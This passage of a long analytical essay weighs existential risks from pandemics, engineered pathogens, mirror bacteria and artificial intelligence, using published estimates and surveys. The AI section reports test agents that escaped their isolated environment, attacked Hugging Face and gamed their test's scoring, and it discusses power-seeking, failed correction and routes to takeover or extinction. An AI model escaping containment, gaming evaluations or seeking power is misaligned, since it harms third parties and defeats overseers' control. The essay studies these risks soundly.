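|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, sixth century | About 25 million | Over 10% of the world |
| Black Death, fourteenth century | Tens of millions | Over 25% of Europe |
| Epidemics among three Native American peoples after European contact | Unknown | 86%, 95% and 98% |
| Influenza, 1918 | More than 50 million | About 3% of the world |
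| Covid-19, 2020 and 2021 | About 15 million | About 0.2% of the world |

The Covid row uses the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, which also counts people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. The other rows are based mainly on Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

The losses in the Americas after 1492 were proportionally the worst. Several new diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to any of them, and war and displacement added to the deaths. The Western Abenaki of New England lost 98% of their population, yet Abenaki communities still exist. If the whole world lost 98%, 166 million people would survive. MacAskill thinks a world with half that many people would probably rebuild its industry.

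### Why disease seldom wipes out a species

In 2006 the ecologist Katherine Smith and two colleagues reviewed the 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500 and found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of them.

A disease that lives in only one species tends to run out of hosts. Suppose each infected person at first infects R others. If everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

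z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

If each infected person would infect three others on average in a population with no immunity (R = 3), 94% of people would eventually catch the disease (z = 94%) and about 490 million never would. In practice more would escape infection, because frightened people stay at home and some communities have little contact with the rest of the world. Some of those infected would also survive, often because of rare genetic resistance. A strain that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favors less deadly strains.

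Most of the exceptions involve a disease that could also live in other species. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention a rat on Christmas Island and several amphibians. The native rats probably caught their disease from black rats that came by ship, and the fungus that kills frogs survives in species it does not kill. Because other species carry the disease, it can still infect the last few members of a dying species, even if they are scattered.

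Deliberate design might remove some of these limits. Natural selection favors spread rather than lethality, so it seldom produces a pathogen with extreme levels of both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment each exist in some known disease, but that no known disease combines them. Untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, for example, and the 1918 flu reached almost every community in the world. Controversial experiments have already made some viruses more transmissible or more lethal. But a designer could not remove the limits imposed by distance or human genetic variety, and a designed pathogen would keep evolving after its release, perhaps becoming milder.

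In almost every year of the last century, at least one country had an offensive biological weapons programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any of these programmes tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted human extinction and sought biological weapons to cause it, but lacked the ability.

### Three estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie

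The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most experts, and nobody had checked how accurate their forecasts were.

The second starts from a detailed assessment of American research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which put the chance that an accident causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that three quarters of the research happens in other countries. They also assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. This gives a risk of between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500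 per century. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is proportional to it. If it were 1 in 100, the upper estimate would be 1 in 125.

For the third estimate, they extend the pattern of past attacks and wars. In the data on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack with ten times as many victims is about a third as likely. If this continues indefinitely,

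P(an attack kills more than x people) = x^(−0.5)

The chance that an attack kills 5 billion people is about 1 in 71,000. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 7,100 per century. The same method applied to wars gives 1 in 20,000.

Extrapolating from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills 5 billion is extremely uncertain. The terrorism data also seem to count the injured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is by Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands of people but killed about a dozen. Counting only deaths would lower the estimate. But they also point out that estimates based on history leave out the main reason for concern, that new technology could give far more people access to such weapons.

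### What prevention would cost per year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then ask whether prevention is worth the money. They estimate that it would cost about $250 billion to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The cost of saving one year of life is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is now the share of the risk that the spending removes. They assume that better health systems would remove 20% of the harm from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because the makers of such a pathogen would try to defeat medicine. For extinction, L is about 10¹⁶ life-years, from 10 billion people living for roughly another million years.

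| Threat | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey | $0.13 to $5 |
| Extinction, laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, power law | $18 to $50 |

The extinction rows depend heavily on the assumption that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. If humanity faced Thorstad's constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, it could expect only about five more centuries, and every extinction cost in the table would be 2,000 times as high. The power-law estimate would then be $36,000 to $100,000 per life-year. That is still cheaper than preventing the smaller attacks, but no longer far below what rich countries pay for ordinary health care, which is often up to $100,000 per life-year.

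Millett and Snyder-Beattie reach a similar result by discounting future benefits by 1% a year, which raises the cost under the power-law model to between $110,000 and $310,000. Reducing the risk is then competitive with health care on cost only under the survey estimate.

The table also leaves out natural pandemics. Preventing them might justify the spending even without counting the risk of extinction. The World Bank, whose figures the paper uses, thought the improved health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. If one as deadly as the 1918 flu happens each century, preventing a fifth of its deaths would save 10 million lives, at about $500 per life-year.

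### Five steps to extinction

A critical review of *The Precipice* arrives at a much lower risk than Ord by splitting the disaster into five steps and giving each a rough probability:

1. A pathogen with the right properties to kill everyone is biologically possible (1%).
2. It becomes technically feasible to make within a century (10%).
3. Someone makes it and releases it (20%).
4. Public health measures fail in every major country (10%).
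5. Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10%).

Multiplied together, these give 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times as high.

Ord did not split his estimate into steps, but if five steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 51% for them to multiply to 1 in 30. The first step contributes most to the gap, since 51% is about 50 times the review's 1%, while the others differ by factors of between 2.5 and 5. The main disagreement is therefore over whether any pathogen could be lethal enough, spread far enough and stay hidden long enough to kill more than 99.9999% of people. The reviewer doubts it because changing one property of a pathogen usually affects the others. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those infected.

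On the third step, the reviewer argues that few groups want to kill everyone, and that any that do could hardly test a pathogen on enough people without being noticed. A state might manage the testing but would gain little from a weapon that also killed its own citizens.

The low total probably counts some obstacles twice. A pathogen passes the first step only if infected people can travel widely before anyone quarantines them, so the chance that quarantine then fails should be well above 10%. If the last two steps were 50% each, the total would be 1 in 20,000. Ord's estimate also includes collapses and lock-ins with many survivors, which the review does not count.

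| Estimate for engineered pathogens | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Ord, including collapse and lock-in | 1 in 30 |
| 2008 survey, by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 7,100 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 20,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625,000 |
| Five-step review | 1 in 500,000 |

The two highest numbers are direct judgements, and the other four are products of several factors. But the superforecasters' 0.01% is also a direct judgement and is close to the power-law results, so the difference in method does not fully explain the spread. A risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 seems easier to defend than either end of the table, because the low estimates are based largely on history before modern biotechnology and the high ones depend on a pathogen that may not be possible.

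### Wildfire and Stealth

A pandemic could also destroy a society without infecting everyone. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this might happen, which it calls "Wildfire" and "Stealth".

In a Wildfire pandemic, a lethal and very contagious respiratory disease appears in several travel hubs at once. Workers who keep power, water and food supplies running reasonably fear for their lives and stop going to work, so people who never catch the disease may die without these services. The same fear would keep people apart and slow the spread, which makes Wildfire more likely to cause a collapse than extinction.

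In a Stealth pandemic, a virus with a long incubation period, like HIV, infects most of humanity before many people fall ill. Starting from one infection, 33 doublings are enough to reach 8.3 billion people. At one doubling a month, this would take less than three years, though the spread would slow as the virus ran out of people to infect. Untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so nearly everyone could be infected before doctors noticed anything.

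A disease that spreads long before it causes symptoms would come closer to causing extinction, because nobody would know whom to avoid. But a disease this slow would also leave time to find a treatment. Effective drugs for HIV arrived about 15 years after doctors first described AIDS, and governments would work much faster if most of the world were infected.

Gopal and colleagues claim that today's preparations, such as rapid vaccines and N95 masks, would "reliably fail" in both scenarios. That seems too strong for masks in a Wildfire pandemic, where even imperfect protection would slow the spread, but a vaccine that takes months would come too late to keep the power on.

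### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a mirror image, as a left hand mirrors a right. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. Nobody has made one, and evolution cannot produce one from existing life.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients are identical to their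 mirror images, and there are enough of these that it could plausibly grow outside a laboratory. The 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to create mirror life, cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Such an organism would escape most of the limits on natural disease. It could live in soil and water, so it would not die out when its human hosts did, and people could not avoid it by keeping apart. It could also destroy crops. Mirror-image antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat the world's forests and fields with them. Of the dangers in this section, it comes closest to the kind of disaster that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe as being everywhere on Earth.

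How immune systems would respond to mirror organisms is still uncertain. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls this the next big thing for scientists to check, which they could do without making any mirror organism. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is weaker. Some sugars that help immune systems recognise cells already vary in handedness between species. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers think it is too early for alarms and moratoriums, since nobody has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous.

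Most scientific bodies that have taken a position favour caution:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- A statement from a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
- WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and has few foreseeable benefits.
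- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum on governance in March 2026. According to United Nations University, its brief rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by scientists at the National University of Singapore. No binding worldwide ban exists, and funding rules often do not cover private money. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) aims to stop anyone, anywhere from creating mirror organisms. RAND recommends that the United States work with China in particular, because cooperating only with allies could start a competition that everyone needs to avoid. It also favours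 openness because it considers secrecy infeasible and destabilising.

The hardest question is where research toward mirror life should stop. Mirror-image molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on research into these molecules, and WHO does not treat the molecules themselves as a focus of concern. Some scientists would stop short of building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, while others want to use a mirror ribosome for manufacturing.

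In February 2026, the WHO still thought mirror life was at least a decade away. But researchers at the University of Minnesota have since assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, and commentators in The Straits Times do not consider it alive. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026), a report on a September meeting in Singapore, suggests mirror life could come sooner than scientists expected in 2024.

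Ord's table omits this risk, and any particular probability for it would be hard to justify. Prevention looks unusually easy, though, because few people could attempt the work today, and they would give up little by not doing it.

### Does AI help novices?

AI could increase biological risk by helping more people make known pathogens or by helping experts design worse ones. The best evidence concerns the first risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants only handled a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with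 the companies' usual biological safeguards switched off. The other half could use only the internet.

Access to AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People using AI often got wrong suggestions for DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

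The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Some results suggested a benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

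Anthropic had released one of these models, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards a month before the trial because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The trial suggests that the model helped beginners only modestly, as they did not know enough to spot wrong answers. Trained biologists would spot more. The participants also had an equipped laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have to set one up without attracting attention. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI, because companies have released much more capable models since 2025.

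A beginner who could copy a known virus would still be far from designing one that could end humanity. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, found that AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, according to a blog post about the report. This finding bears directly on the second step of the five-step estimate, and better prediction would affect the risk of extinction more than better laboratory coaching would.

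### Defences

GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might each have the information to start a pandemic alone. Its title lists the three things a defence has to do.

Companies that make DNA to order can delay misuse by checking whether a customer has a good reason to want a dangerous sequence. These checks cost little and hardly affect ordinary research, but they work only if nearly every supplier takes part, since a malicious buyer needs just one that does not. They are also less effective against a state with its own laboratories. The main barrier for states is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had a support staff of three in 2017.

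**Detect.** Laboratories can look for unknown pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If such a system detected a Stealth virus once it had infected one person in 10,000, about 20 of the 33 doublings would have passed. At one doubling a month, that would leave more than a year to respond. Detection would help much less against Wildfire, which would be obvious within days or weeks.

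To defend against pandemics, Gopal and colleagues want protective equipment that reliably blocks infection, along with ventilation and germ-killing lights in buildings. An epidemic shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case. If each case would normally cause three, cleaner air that prevented 60% of infections would reduce this to 1.2, so the epidemic would still grow. Masks that prevented half of the remaining infections would reduce it to 0.6.

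Those percentages are invented, and no trial has shown that any combination of these measures would stop a pandemic as severe as Wildfire. Good respirators for essential workers look like the safest purchase, because they would work against almost any airborne disease and let those workers keep the power and water running. Governments would have to buy them in advance, since factories could not make enough in the first few weeks of a pandemic. Equipment that cleans indoor air takes longer to install and would do little against a virus that spreads through sex or blood, as HIV does. But it works before anyone detects a new disease, and it could prevent some flu and colds every winter even if no engineered pandemic came.

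## Artificial intelligence

Ord and both groups in the forecasting tournament rank AI first among existential risks. Their main reason is that people could build machines more capable than any that exist today and then permanently lose control of them, or use them to make a dictatorship permanent.

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers and make sales calls, though the agents still make mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), AI has also answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents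 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and outwit it. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident. It shows that agents can cooperate on something their makers did not intend and get past barriers meant to contain them, but not that they sought lasting power or could have survived a determined effort to stop them. Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity* that companies can still simply shut off a system that misbehaves.

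### The argument for loss of control

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will exceed human ability in most of the skills that matter for running the world.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. People will fail to correct or stop them in time.
4. The systems will then kill everyone or take power from people for good.

Pursuing a goal, in this sense, only means choosing actions that make some outcome more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

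If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the four can be multiplied, and a 56% chance for each would give Ord's 10%. The best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. For that to be even 95% likely once such AI exists, the last three premises would each need a probability of about 98%.

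### Superhuman ability

Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI ability is not limited to the human level, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Progress might speed up at that level, because AI systems that do AI research could help build better ones. Whether this "intelligence explosion" happens depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten take about 26 years.

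Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may have begun, since AI coding agents now do crucial work in AI engineering. They count a paper by Thorstad among the strongest arguments against an explosion.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Likewise, a new AI method has to become a product that organisations then learn to use and trust, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are far more powerful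 than their ancestors because they have better tools rather than better brains, and AI could be another such tool.

Electricity may be a poor guide to the speed of AI adoption, though. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Slow adoption would also delay superhuman AI, not prevent it. It is a better argument against the third premise, because it would give people more time to find and fix mistakes.

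### Unintended goals

Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting a large neural network until it behaves well on training examples and tasks, not by writing down its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say such a network is grown rather than designed, so engineers cannot inspect its plans. Different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example. OpenAI set its agents a hacking test, and many of them targeted the scoring.

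Most unintended goals would be harmless in themselves, so the argument also relies on the claim that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Capable systems with quite different goals might therefore all try to secure these things and prevent people from taking them away. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but deny that every capable AI must seek power. They think whether an AI does so depends on the system and the limits people place on it.

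Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised one of the better objections with Soares at a public event in March 2026. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people value. This makes crude misunderstandings unlikely, since a system told to cure cancer would know that nobody wants it to kill the patients. But a system could understand what people value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand a victim's wishes. The objection works only if training on human writing also shapes what a system tries to do, and good behaviour in today's systems is only modest evidence that it would do so in much more capable ones.

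### Failed correction

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks people will manage the dangers of AI as they arise. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argues that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures, that breakthroughs in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect companies to test systems where mistakes have minor consequences before trusting them with anything important.

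The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues on the same podcast that nobody could guarantee control forever, because that would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more. That standard is too high, since nobody can guarantee that a dam will never fail either. The relevant question is how small the risk can be made. But Yampolskiy also says that humanity gets no second chance after an existential failure, which does make the acceptable risk very low. Even a 1% yearly chance would be far too high, since such a failure would then probably happen within a century.

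Learning from mistakes works well if early mistakes are small and easy to notice, but badly if a system behaves differently in use than in tests, or if people depend on it too much to turn it off. Shutting down a chatbot costs its owner some money, but shutting down the systems that run a country's hospitals, payments and power grid could kill people. A race between companies or countries would also leave less time for testing. Rendall and colleagues fear that an American attempt to reach superhuman AI before China would cause a race to the bottom on safety.

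Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in the podcast's interviews. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could eventually settle both questions, but evidence that a failure is unrecoverable might come too late to act on.

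### How hard extinction would be

The fourth premise is the subject of a 2025 study at RAND, an American research organisation. The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They didn't ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer describes what they found about three possible methods:

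- **Nuclear weapons:** probably not. Even if AI launched every warhead in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.
- **Disease:** plausible. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- **Climate change:** not with carbon dioxide, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could get them made without international monitors noticing.

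To cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going without human support. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these four conditions was missing.

The last requirement matters because society would collapse long before the last person died, and something would still have to find the survivors. Most hazards, such as asteroids and pathogens, can't search for people in submarines or on remote islands. Being scattered protects survivors only while each group's fate is independent of the others'. An intelligent adversary would remove that independence, since it could learn from each attack and adapt when people changed their defences. But it would also have to produce its own electricity, spare parts and fuel without human workers,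 which no present AI system could do.

The results are less reassuring than the team's hypothesis. The researchers could not rule out two of the three methods, and they thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticises this advice, noting that many leading AI researchers warn of extinction. Their warnings are evidence that informed people are worried, but they don't establish how an AI system would reach the last survivors.

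A better criticism is that AI systems could cause human extinction without meeting the first requirement, an objective of killing people. Humans have driven many species to extinction unintentionally by taking their land, and AI systems that needed ever more land and energy could do the same to humans. This would probably be slower than an attack, so people would have more time to resist it.

Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis of October 2026 distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Evidence that AI could cause one of them is not evidence that it could cause another. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, while someone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk in two:

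P(existential) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. They give no numbers. As an illustration, if C has a 10% chance and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. If there is a further 2% chance that people lose power permanently without such a catastrophe, the total is 2.5%, and four fifths of it comes from the second term. Showing that humanity would survive an attack by AI therefore does not show that the existential risk from AI is low.

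### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if no AI system turned against them. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because other workers have wages to spend on it.

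If AI systems did most of the work, most people would have no wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster competitors. Governments could try to protect human workers, but companies could use their growing profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. Making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough, because the owners would face the same competition.

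People might get richer at first. If humans now receive all the world's income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, then after 50 years they will be 2.7 times as rich but receive only about 2% of all income. Most of the economy would then serve other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction.

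In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people would not let this happen quietly, and that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, demand new laws and fight over technology, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a major social conflict before the most advanced systems exist.

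He seems right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But either side could win a conflict over AI, and strikers have little leverage once machines can do their jobs. People would have the best chance of winning while the economy still depended on their work. Handing over decisions is also not a catastrophe in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki consider it an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose every realistic way to take the decisions back, and this is the hardest part of the scenario to establish.

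### Dictatorship

Even dictators need soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and regimes have fallen when enough of these people refused to obey. AI could remove this check on power by doing their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

The risk of someone using AI to establish a dictatorship is greatest when the AI does exactly what its controller wants. Better methods of making AI obey would reduce the risk of losing control of it but could make dictatorship more likely, unless laws or technical limits also restricted what any one person could order. Similarly, concentrating AI development in one closely guarded project might prevent careless competition but would give great power to whoever ran the project.

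To be permanent, a dictatorship would also have to spread across the world or at least become safe from every rival. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that the first country with superhuman AI could dominate all the others, perhaps by finding their missile submarines or building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. If they are right, AI is more likely to strengthen several authoritarian states than to create a single world dictatorship.

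*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts judged that five risks, including the centralisation of power, had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 even if people took practical precautions. But the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the result is little help in estimating the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

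### What surveys show

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other researchers have since asked other groups the same question or a similar one.

| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
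| AI researchers, December 2024 | Fewer than 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Language models, November 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The question has no date, so the answers may cover much more than this century. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The researchers disagreed widely in 2023, when the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

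The research group AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. The table gives only the answers to the general wording of the question. Across three wordings, 1,489 researchers gave a mean of 18.2%. On the general wording, the median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited took part, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that at least 95% of respondents in 2023 answered a question that mentioned extinction, so it was not the case that worried respondents answered such questions while others skipped them. Worried researchers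 could still have been more willing to take part in the survey.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on researchers' forecasts. In the 2024 survey, the typical researcher gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since wording can shift their answers to a technical question by 56 years, their estimates of extinction risk deserve little trust as precise numbers.

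Estimates of the risk can also change within an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the Harvard audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after they heard Soares present the case for expecting extinction and answer Kestin's questions. The audience had been asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These numbers are small, and people who attend such a talk are not typical, but they suggest that a newcomer's estimate depends heavily on whom they have just heard.

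In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Loss of control was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, but longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

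The agreement among the 241 models is weak evidence about the risk because their answers are not independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. The study is more useful as a record of what people will hear if they ask a chatbot, which is that there is a consensus near 10%, although human experts have not reached one.

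Several well-known people also say 10%, but for different outcomes and periods. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but added that nobody knows how to estimate that chance. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade above 10%. Ord's 10% covers a whole century and includes outcomes with survivors. A constant risk of 10% per decade would mean a risk of about 65% over a century, so Hinton and Hubinger are much more pessimistic than Ord unless they expect nearly all the danger to come in the next ten years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

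As with the tournament's specialists, selection may bias these estimates. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story more than a decade old. Selection could also bias the estimates in the opposite direction, because people who expected disaster might refuse to work on AI.

### How AI could lower other risks

AI could also make other catastrophes less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could help monitor arms control agreements, reduce the misjudgements that lead to war, and create enough wealth to ease conflicts over scarce resources. It could also speed up development of vaccines and crops that grow in poor light. But they warn an AI race could make nuclear war more likely. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI systems are also harder to count than missiles, so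 two governments could each believe they would win a war.

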